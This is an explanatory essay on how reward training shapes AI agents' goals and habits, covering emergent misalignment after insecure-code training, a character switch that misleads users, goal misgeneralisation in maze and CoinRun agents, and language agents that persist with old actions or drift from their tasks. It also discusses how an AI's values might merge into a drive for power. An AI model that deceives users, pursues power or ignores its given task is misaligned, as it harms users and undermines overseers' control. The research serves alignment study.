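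This account explains some results that the small policy with its red light cannot. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people, a response that training had never strengthened. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character in general. The effect went away when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions. Strengthening by cues could also explain this second result, since the explicit request may have become the cue for the bad behaviour.

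An experiment by Berglund and colleagues is harder to explain by reward. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when told to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. The name in the prompt had become a cue for a behaviour that the training data had only described. A model that behaves in a special way in one situation may therefore have learned to do so from a description of how such a character acts there.

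Ordinary conversation can shift the character as well. Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to how much a model resembles the Assistant. Emotional conversations moved some models away from the Assistant end of this direction, and their behaviour changed accordingly. The direction already existed before the training that shaped the Assistant, and it seemed to represent helpful human professionals then.

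Training might also produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. In a hypothetical example, a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads the user even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

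If a cue switches the character, many traits should change, such as tone, knowledge and honesty, even those that training didn't target. The change should be narrower if the cue activates a single motivation that reward strengthened. A test that records only the rewarded action can't distinguish between these explanations. Both can also happen at once, since reward training may strengthen a particular response and the character most likely to give it.

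The Assistant's preferences sometimes appear outside its own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. When the model continued the user's words, it predicted the side that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variations, it still leaned towards the preferred task, while the version without the later training mostly stayed close to even odds. This is evidence that a preference can spread beyond the situation training targeted, though it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing anything.

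Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the characters explain. They expect reward training on a much larger scale to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Such training grew substantially during 2025, but they did not find that their account became a worse guide to models' behaviour.

### Vagueness and the fit with human learning

Critics of shard theory complain that it has no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Without these, almost any behaviour could be attributed to some shard. Mallen and Shlegeris's term "motivation" has the same problem, because any behaviour can be described as a collection of motivations to do exactly what the agent does in each situation. They regard this breadth as useful, since it lets the same terms cover habits and goals. But it also means that the description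 can't be wrong until someone predicts what behaviour a motivation will produce in a new situation.

Measuring a computation's influence on actions would make the idea of a shard more precise. A researcher can remove the computation from the network and calculate how much the network's action probabilities change, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the small policy after ten rewarded presses, removing the red light's weight returns the chance of pressing under the light from 0.91 to 0.5, for a divergence of 0.54. With the light off, removing the weight changes nothing, so the divergence is 0. The weight therefore influences the policy only when the light is on. In a large network, it is hard to know what to remove, because no single weight corresponds to a cue.

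People also may not learn in the way Pope and Turner describe. Much of what people want comes from imitation or from what others tell them, not from their own rewards. Twin studies also suggest that attitudes and other traits are partly heritable, which seems to conflict with the idea that values grow out of experience. One reply is that mathematical ability is heritable too, even though the genome is very unlikely to encode algebra. Genes may affect how people learn, or what they find rewarding, without specifying their values. Udell also objects that people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. If crude inborn circuits determine what gets strengthened, it isn't clear how wisdom could improve the process.

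The salt-starved rats are also hard to reconcile with the theory, because past reward could not have created their attraction to the salt lever. If inborn circuits produced it, as Byrnes suggests, then some motivations are not computations that reward has strengthened.

None of this rules out shard theory for AI. An artificial network has no inherited appetites, and engineers know exactly how reward changes its weights. But a language model does not start reward training from nothing either, since it can already imitate characters. The theory's most secure claim about such models is only that reward strengthens existing computations in the situations where they occur.

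### Would reflection merge separate motivations?

A capable system might notice that its motivations conflict and work out a single aim that covers them all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects reflection to be among the main influences on what powerful AIs want, and objected that the behavioural selection model leaves it out. Mallen has since agreed that the omission is important and that reflection may even turn out to be the main influence.

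Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how such a merger could happen. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians, for example, have replaced many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. An AI that started out curious, eager for new tools and inclined to stockpile resources might come to value power over the world in general. Motivations once confined to particular tasks would then affect everything it did.

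This might not happen until well after training. Ngo compares it to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election. An evaluator who tested the AI before then would correctly find separate, limited motivations, but that finding would later stop being true.

Ngo also gives reasons why an AI's values may merge only partly. An agent that cares about its present values has reason to resist replacing them with simpler ones. People feel little need to explain their tastes in food by a single principle, and AIs may be under less pressure to simplify than people are, since a network can be larger than a brain and learn from more data. Training can also make values narrower. If an AI values resources in general but then trains only on tasks where money is the sole resource, valuing only money gets just as much reward, and the broader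 value may fade.

Udell expects something more like a negotiation, in which the separate motivations settle on a common rule that satisfies each one in its own kind of situation. For example, an agent might be honest with customers and aim for high scores when it writes code. A rule that combines the two works as long as the situations don't overlap, but it doesn't determine what the agent will do when a customer asks whether its code really works and an honest answer would lower its score. Many different rules fit the familiar cases equally well, so even a complete record of the agent's behaviour in them would not show which rule it had adopted.

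For a model with frozen weights, such a rule exists only in the text the model is working with. If nothing from a conversation is stored, the next one starts with the separate motivations that training produced. The rule can last only if the model saves it in notes it reads later, or if developers train the model further on what it wrote.

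## Agents trained to reach objects in mazes

Small agents that learn to play simple video games start from random weights and have never seen any text, so whatever they learn to seek must come from the rewards, the game and the design of the network. The effect of reward training is harder to isolate in language models, which have already learned to imitate many characters and something about how graders work. The small agents are therefore a closer counterpart than language models to a rat in a box with a lever.

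### A coin and a piece of cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

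Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same score in training. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels. An agent making random rightward moves did almost as well, bumping into the coin in 55.5 per cent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

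It was still unclear whether the agent was running to the right or to the wall. The training method produces an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, and a coin's presence didn't noticeably change it. The experimenters then made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which suggests that the actor had learned to run right and was using a different proxy for the coin than the critic. The critic guides the actor only during training, so the two didn't have to agree afterwards.

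Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Another agent, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, behaved less predictably, going to the cheese in some new mazes and heading for the corner in others.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Alex Turner, studied what determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two forked at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a guess based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close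 to the corner, and if it was close to the fork in both steps and straight-line distance.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several context-dependent goals, as shard theory would predict. But an agent that was always attracted to both the cheese and the corner might also switch between them, by favouring whichever was nearer. Such an agent, if it were planning, should count only the steps to each. Mini and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that straight-line distance seemed to matter too, as if the sight of nearby cheese triggered the pursuit. This evidence is weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowers the accuracy of predictions of the agent's choice only to 81.7 per cent. They are also less sure that this distance affects the choice than that the number of steps does.

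The researchers also examined the network's activity about halfway through, where it holds 128 grids of numbers. Eleven of these grids had high values at the cheese's position. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 grids often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though some places were hard to steer it to. In another test, they recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in view, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity as the agent moved through the maze, the agent went for the cheese much less.

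Subtracting the vector resembles outcome devaluation, but it is closer to hiding the food, which also stops a hungry rat from approaching it. In many mazes, the subtraction had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The 11 grids track where the cheese is, and changing where an agent "sees" cheese is different from changing how much it values cheese.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

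The coin and cheese experiments each used a few agents with one training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically varied the training history. Their agents moved around mazes on an eight-by-eight grid, with a new maze in every episode. Each maze contained one goal object with a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Reaching the object earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each move that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1, which favoured short routes. The episode ended after 200 moves if the agent hadn't reached the object.

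Brown and Young first trained twelve agents on one object each, for three million moves. They then copied each agent and trained the copies for a second stage on every possible red or black object, which gave 96 more agents. For their later modelling, they added agents that had trained with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward.

In the tests, the experimenters put two objects in the maze at once. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Training had not taught the agents to choose between objects, so they could easily have behaved erratically.

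To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The scores predict choices by this formula:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

For example, if A leads by 200 points, the agent should choose A 76 per cent of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each of the rest. Excluding near-ties, they were right for 89.7 per cent of those pairs, averaged over the larger set of almost 300 agents, which includes those trained with distractors. So most of an agent's choices fit a single ranking, and an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C.

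However, a consistent ranking of situations is not evidence of a goal. The small lever-pressing policy described earlier, with one weight per cue, would rank situations just as consistently, though it could not respond to a change in the reward's value.

### What the agents came to prefer

The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour, though not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, while black had the least, probably because it was also the colour of the maze walls.

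Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, matching the colour of its original goal instead of the shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Computer images store red and green in separate channels, and yellow is a mixture of the two. An agent that had learned to find yellow lines through the green channel would barely detect a red line but could still detect a yellow gem. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line, which looks like a preference for shape but probably came from the same reliance on one channel.

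Which channel an agent used depended partly on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the same training with different random starting points, and some agents developed the opposite preference. After training on white lines, only one agent out of 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young trained each of their agents from only one random starting point, although the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. The stronger influence of shape is therefore best treated as specific to their images and network, not as a general result of reward training.

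The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was drawn to crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal kept much of its attraction. The second stage gave the agents little incentive to lose these preferences, because ignoring blue diamonds earns no extra reward in a maze without any.

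An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained on the red cross alone, and its preference for red grew stronger. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably, but order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

One explanation is that the agent already approached red things, so it could reach the red cross without learning anything about crosses. The training records support this. Many agents did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some did not when the new goal had a feature that already attracted them. Long training can also make a network slower to learn in general, but that would have slowed learning about the new feature whether or not the two goals shared another feature. Brown and Young found that agents learned less about the new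 feature when the goals shared another one.

### The parallel with blocking in animals

Psychologists call a very similar effect in animals "blocking". Leon Kamin described it in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), and *Classical Conditioning* explains the basic procedure. An animal first learns that a light comes before an electric shock. The experimenter then presents a sound together with the light before each shock. When the animal later hears the sound alone, it shows no reaction, even though a shock followed the sound every time during training. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions researchers who had difficulty reproducing the effect in rats.

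Kamin's explanation was that animals learn only when something surprises them, and the light had already made the shock predictable. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula, which *How common is a common error term?* sets out:

change in a cue's strength = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the maximum strength that the shock can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the shock. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, the crucial step was to calculate one error from all the cues together instead of a separate error for each.

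Suppose λ is 1 and the two rates multiply to 0.2. The light alone gains strength just as the stored value of a lever press does, reaching 0.89 after ten pairings. When the sound is added, the error is only 0.11, so the sound gains about 0.02 on the first trial. Its strength never gets much above 0.05, however long the pairings continue. If the light and the sound had appeared together from the start, each would have reached 0.5.

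Brown and Young's model of their agents, which they call latent policy gradients, works in much the same way. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of each network with ten numbers, matching the total number of colours and shapes. These numbers determine how much each feature is worth to the agent. An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. When the maze contains one object, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the lever-pressing policy.

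The model then "trains" these numbers on the same sequence of goals as the real agent, by nudging them in whatever direction makes reaching the goal more likely. Without distractors, each nudge is proportional to:

(1 − τv) × σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

The factor (1 − τv) plays the same role as the error term in Rescorla and Wagner's model. It shrinks as v, the value of the whole object, rises, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The constant τ comes from a small bonus for keeping choices uncertain, which stops the values from growing without limit. Brown and Young fitted a τ of about 0.7, so a goal's value levels off at about 1.4, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 80 per cent of the time.

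A simplified version, in which all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, reproduces both the persistence and the blocking:

| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.70 because it is red. The remaining 0.70 is split between the color red and the cross shape, so the shape gains half of what it would have gained without the first stage. The diamond keeps its value because it never appears again.

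Some shapes and colours attract the agents more than others, so the full model allows different learning rates for different features. The fitted rate was 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for rings and plusses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. All this takes 57 settings, which are the same for every agent.

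Given only the training history, the fitted model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs, or 79 per cent on a stricter measure that leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version that used only the last training stage scored 77 and 72 per cent, which confirms that early training matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so order effects such as blocking, though real, explain only a small part of the differences between agents. In a harder test, the model was fitted to agents trained in one stage and predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two, with about half the error of a model that treated every outcome as equally likely.

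The simplified version also makes a prediction that takes a third stage of training to test. After the sequence in the last row of the table, a red diamond is worth 1.75, more than the ceiling of 1.4. If the red diamond is the goal in the third stage, its value should therefore fall, even though reaching it earns a reward every time. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes a similar effect in animals. Rescorla trained two signals separately and then presented them together with the same reward, after which animals responded less to each.

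Rescorla's formula describes how strongly past pairings have linked a cue to an outcome. The strength of that link could not explain why salt-starved rats suddenly approached a lever they had always avoided. But link strengths predict the maze agents' choices fairly well, so those choices can be explained without assuming that the agents considered the objects' current value.

### Would the agent stop if the object became worthless?

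The preference tests show which features attract an agent, but they leave much open about which of the four possibilities applies. An agent that heads for anything red could have a standing goal of reaching red things, or the sight of red could trigger a habit of approaching.

The agents could have been acting from habit even though they found their way through mazes they had never seen. They were not repeating a fixed sequence of moves, but training had covered a huge variety of mazes, and a stored rule for stepping around walls towards something red would work in new ones too. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation does not rule out habit either. It counts behaviour as goal-directed if the path looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a simple mechanical rule. In their example, an agent that went efficiently to the place where the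 goal used to be passed with a probability of 0.9999. This tests whether the agent has a destination, and the result would be the same if the destination had lost all its value.

A devaluation test that only sets the reward for red crosses to zero cannot show whether the agent goes to them out of habit. The agent will certainly keep going to them, like the frozen lever-pressing policy, because nothing it observes in the maze shows the change. A rat would likewise keep pressing a lever if its pellets had been poisoned in a storeroom it had never entered. Adams and Dickinson's rats, however, had experienced the change in the food's value, because they had eaten it and fallen ill before their test.

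The experimenter could give the agent a similar experience by letting it learn again for a while. Schulz and Scheuber suggest changing the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase. In a maze, this could mean placing the agent right beside a red cross, so that it doesn't have to find the cross, and giving zero or negative reward for reaching it. The experimenter would then freeze the weights and test the agent in full-sized mazes. However, the same weights control approach in both phases. If the agent now avoided red crosses from across a maze, it might be predicting that the route leads to something bad, or the extra training might only have weakened its tendency to approach anything red.

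Retraining only the critic's output would avoid this problem but would leave every move the same, because the actor and the critic in Brown and Young's agents share the layers that process the picture but have separate outputs.

A fair test would therefore need an agent that can learn that an object's value has changed without a change to its weights. One could add a strip to the edge of the picture, showing a small image of each shape, with a bar through any shape that currently loses the agent points. During training, crosses, plusses and rings would sometimes have a bar, but diamonds would always be worth reaching. In the test, a bar would appear through the diamond for the first time. An agent that had memorised a response to each familiar combination would probably keep going to diamonds, while one that used the strip to look up an object's value would stop. An agent that stops should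 still go to diamonds when the bar is through the cross; otherwise, the change in the strip might just have confused it. Separate tests would have to vary the surroundings, while keeping diamonds valuable and within reach, to find out whether a cue switches the goal on.

Other designs give the agent a goal as an input. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot with two routes to action. The habitual route uses only what the robot has seen. The goal-directed route also receives a picture of something to reach, and it searches for an intention that should lead there. The program picks this picture from the robot's memories of its best-rewarded positions. The robot then combines the two routes, relying more on whichever is more certain. An experimenter could lower the reward recorded with those memories without changing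 the network's weights. The program would then pick a different picture, so the goal-directed route would change at once while the habitual route stayed the same.

The coin, cheese and coloured-object agents have no such input, whereas a language model has its prompt.

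## Language agents that keep acting when the task is removed or replaced

A language agent reads its task in the prompt, so an experimenter can change the task without changing the agent's weights or surroundings. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, did this by blanking out the task and, separately, by replacing it with a new one that made the recorded next action wrong.

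The study used three simulated settings in which an agent issues commands and reads the results. In ALFWorld, the agent moves around a house, finds objects, and cleans, heats, cools or stores them. In ScienceWorld, it does primary-school science experiments, and in WebShop, it uses an online shop.

### Acting on a blank task

In the blank version, Liu and colleagues took prompts from partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions and current surroundings, and it could ask a question instead of acting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3 per cent of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7 per cent in ScienceWorld and 94.6 per cent in WebShop.

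Whether an agent kept acting depended largely on whether its earlier actions suggested a next step. An agent that has just carried a cup to a shelf has an obvious next step, while one that has picked up nothing does not. The table shows how often five models acted in each kind of ALFWorld situation. For the actions taken when there was an obvious next step, the last column shows how often the model's written analysis acknowledged that the task was missing.

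| Model | Acted when a next step was suggested | Acted when the choice was open | Acknowledged the missing task (next step suggested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7% | 14.3% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3% | 58.3% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 89.8% |

The ALFWorld split is exploratory because people reviewed and adjusted the groups afterwards. Liu and colleagues fixed the WebShop groups in advance. In WebShop, GPT-5.6-Sol acted every time when it had already chosen all the product's options, but it also acted in 89.2 per cent of responses when an option such as the size was still open.

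Replacing the written task with "xxxx" is closer to removing a cue than to devaluing the outcome. An agent carrying a cup to a shelf has no reason to infer from "xxxx" that the cup is no longer wanted there. The test shows that these agents don't need a written task to act. A habit triggered by the scene would explain that, but so would a goal the agent had inferred from its earlier actions.

### Could the agent be working out the task?

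In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol nearly always acted when the history pointed to a next step and usually held back when it didn't. This looks much like how a person would behave, since someone who finds a half-laid table and a note too smudged to read will probably finish laying the table. Qwen3-8B fits this description less well. It acted almost as often when the history left the next step open, even though it nearly always noted in its analysis that the task was missing. But some of those actions may have been harmless, such as looking around.

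Liu and colleagues also ran whole episodes with damaged task descriptions, which show how not asking for clarification affects an agent's success. In ALFWorld they cut tasks down to a few keywords, so that "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked what the keywords meant and had little need to. It completed 94.7 per cent of episodes with the full task, 90.0 per cent with the keywords when it could ask, and 94.0 per cent with the keywords when it couldn't. Since it asked nothing in either keyword condition, the gap between the last two figures is probably due to chance.

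In ScienceWorld, the damage removed information that the agent could not recover from the history. One task was to choose the red box if something was above 150°C and the green box if it was below, and the damaged version left out the colours. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 84.0 per cent of episodes with the full tasks but in 52.0 per cent with the damaged ones, although it was allowed to ask questions. In 62 episodes it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one, and in 59 of these it asked no questions.

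So the charitable reading fits the household tasks well but the missing colours poorly. But an agent that picks a box without knowing the rule may not be acting from habit. If its training rewarded finishing tasks and seldom rewarded asking questions, it might reason that a guess is better than nothing. To test whether the old action is a habit, the experimenter has to give the agent a clear goal that the action doesn't serve.

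### A new task that makes the old action wrong

Task replacement does this, and so it is a much closer match to devaluation. Liu and colleagues took a prompt in which the recorded next action was right, such as putting a phone in a drawer, and changed only the task, for example to putting phones in a safe. They checked by replaying each episode that the old action violated the new task and that the agent could still complete the new task from there. They dropped any pair of tasks that shared the same sensible next step. This left 458 pairs, and each model answered each new prompt five times. The measure is:

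persistence = responses that repeat the old action / all responses

As in an extinction test, the agent cannot learn from the test, because its weights are fixed and only its next action is measured. The new task, given before the agent acts, also shows that the old outcome is no longer wanted.

Seven models were tested before and during fine-tuning, which trained them to copy recorded responses to the original kinds of task. The training data did not include the replacement tasks. The table gives persistence before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps.

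| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% → 15.3% | 0.5% → 7.8% | 6.2% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% → 37.9% | 0.2% → 13.3% | 2.3% → 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
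| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 cases. Part of the rise may be due only to the models learning the required format, since a response without a readable action counts as not repeating the old action. But persistence also rose in the same 20 cases between step 20 and step 800, when format should have mattered less.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. After 200 updates, Qwen3-4B's persistence was 12.6 per cent in ALFWorld, 2.6 per cent in ScienceWorld and 34.8 per cent in WebShop, the one setting where copying had slightly lowered it.

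The effect is in the same direction as in overtrained rats, but its size is harder to compare, because persistence needs a baseline, such as how often rats respond when they still value the food. Suppose that, while the old task still stands, an untrained model chooses the recorded action in 30 per cent of responses and a trained model chooses it in 95 per cent. If the trained model still chose that action in 14 per cent of responses under the new task, the new task would have suppressed most of a strong tendency. A rise in persistence from 1 per cent in the untrained model to 14 per cent in the trained one would partly reflect the model having learned the action at all.

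The new task clearly affected most responses, because only Ministral-8B in ALFWorld repeated the old action in more than half of its responses. But avoiding the old action is easier than finding a right one. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on all three settings together. In ALFWorld, it repeated the old action in 7.2 per cent of responses and took a next step known to work in 13.3 per cent. Other steps may also have worked, but many of the remaining responses were probably other kinds of mistakes.

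### The phone in the drawer

An agent may keep behaving as before when its task is replaced because it hasn't registered the new task, just as a rat will keep pressing if the experimenter didn't devalue the reward enough. An experiment by Liu and colleagues makes this explanation unlikely in at least one case. They trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations in which GPT-5.4 wrote out the task before every action. When the new task was to put two phones in the safe, the trained model restated it correctly and then moved the phone to the drawer. It could have completed the task in seven actions, starting by walking to the safe.

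The model had just written down the right task, so it can't have been guessing at an unknown one. Persistence rose in all three settings even when the task was restated in training. In another example, an agent trained to heat food goes to the microwave when told to cool it, although the same model answers correctly when asked whether a microwave is for cooling. Overtrained mice showed a similar gap between what they knew and what they did.

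These are the study's best candidates for habits, but they involve only single actions, and an agent that puts a phone in the wrong place can still move it later.

### Attention to the task, and a penalty for ignoring it

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model draws on each earlier part of the text when it produces a word. During fine-tuning, the models' attention to the task description fell on average and their attention to the current observation rose. In the median case, attention to the task fell in 84 per cent of a model's layers.

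A simplified predictor suggests why. Let it add up a task signal, which stays the same throughout an episode, and a scene signal, which changes at every step. Training then changes the two weights in proportion to:

task weight: task signal × average error

scene weight: average of (error × scene signal)

Suppose the task signal is 1 at two steps, and the error and scene signal are both +1 at the first step and −1 at the second. The average error is 0, so the task weight doesn't change. The scene weight does change, because the error times the scene signal is 1 at both steps. Once the predictor has learned roughly what the task requires, it can remove the remaining errors only by relying more on the scene.

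This illustration doesn't prove that real networks must behave this way. The attention results are also only correlational, and they were measured on different prompts from those in the replacement test. Bouton's theory that animals stop attending to an action once its result is predictable sounds similar, but attention in a network is a set of numerical weights and may have little to do with attention in his sense.

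If the training data give the agent little reason to use the task, one remedy is to supply a reason. Liu and colleagues added a penalty based on how surprising the recorded response is to the model, which they measured by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each word. They compared the surprise under the right task with the surprise under a similar but different one:

R = surprise under the different task / surprise under the right task

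penalty = max(0, log R₀ − log R)

R₀ is the same ratio for the model before fine-tuning. Suppose R₀ is 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.5 and the current ratio has fallen to 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. The penalty is log 1.5 − log 1.25, or about 0.18, and training adds 0.3 times this to the ordinary error. If the surprise under the different task rises to 0.6, the ratio returns to 1.5 and the penalty disappears. Making the old response even less likely under that task brings no further gain.

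The penalty raised average success on kinds of task the models had not trained on from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 47.1 to 52.7 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Three simpler penalties left Qwen3-14B slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning did. In reinforcement learning, a related method cut persistence in ALFWorld from 12.6 to 8.6 per cent and raised success on new kinds of task from 46.7 to 59.4 per cent.

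The penalty works somewhat like varying the value of the pellets when training the lever-pressing policy, because it creates training cases in which the agent can't tell what to do from the scene alone. An agent trained this way is more sensitive to its instructions, but it could still be treating their wording as one more cue.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Some robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, persist much more strongly. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx", and when the experimenters removed the dressing, it still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that robots told to fetch a different object from the same scene nearly always went for the original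 one.

The training probably explains this. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 tasks, against 47.8 per cent for a model that had them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the view of the table was usually enough to identify the task. Such a robot is in much the same position as a rat with one lever and one food, which never has to consider which outcome an action brings.

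Some robot models are more sensitive to their instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two more recent models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to changes in directional words, but only weakly when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

### A key that opens nothing

An agent can also follow its task most of the time and still be drawn to something irrelevant. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that moved through a grid one square at a time. The prompt included the whole grid, a statement that keys open doors and an instruction to take the shortest route to the goal.

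When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the experimenters removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75 per cent of them were towards the key. In a third grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

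The 17 per cent figure is more informative, because fetching that key could take the model out of its way. A key on an equally short route adds no distance, so an agent might reasonably take it just in case. That preference would also have to be compared with how often the model chose the same route without a key on it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key resembles a food cue that makes a rat press a lever somewhat more than it would anyway, since the model mostly pursued the goal and only occasionally went out of its way for the key.

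### Old goals in long conversations

An agent's own history can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), language models managed a simulated investment fund. Their overall goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but they first had to maximise profits for between 2 and 64 trading quarters and then switch back. Most of the models did worse at switching back the longer they had pursued profit. They were more likely to keep polluting stocks they already owned than to buy new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

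To find the cause, the experimenters replaced the profit phase with a single word repeated to the same length. This produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They also replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings. The more random strings there were, the worse the agent did afterwards, apparently because it matched the pattern of its own past messages. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

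The random strings had never served any goal, so an agent that continues them is only repeating itself. This resembles the theory that repetition alone builds habits, except that here the repetition happens within one conversation. When the experimenters cleared the conversation but kept the fund's holdings, longer profit phases no longer led to more drift.

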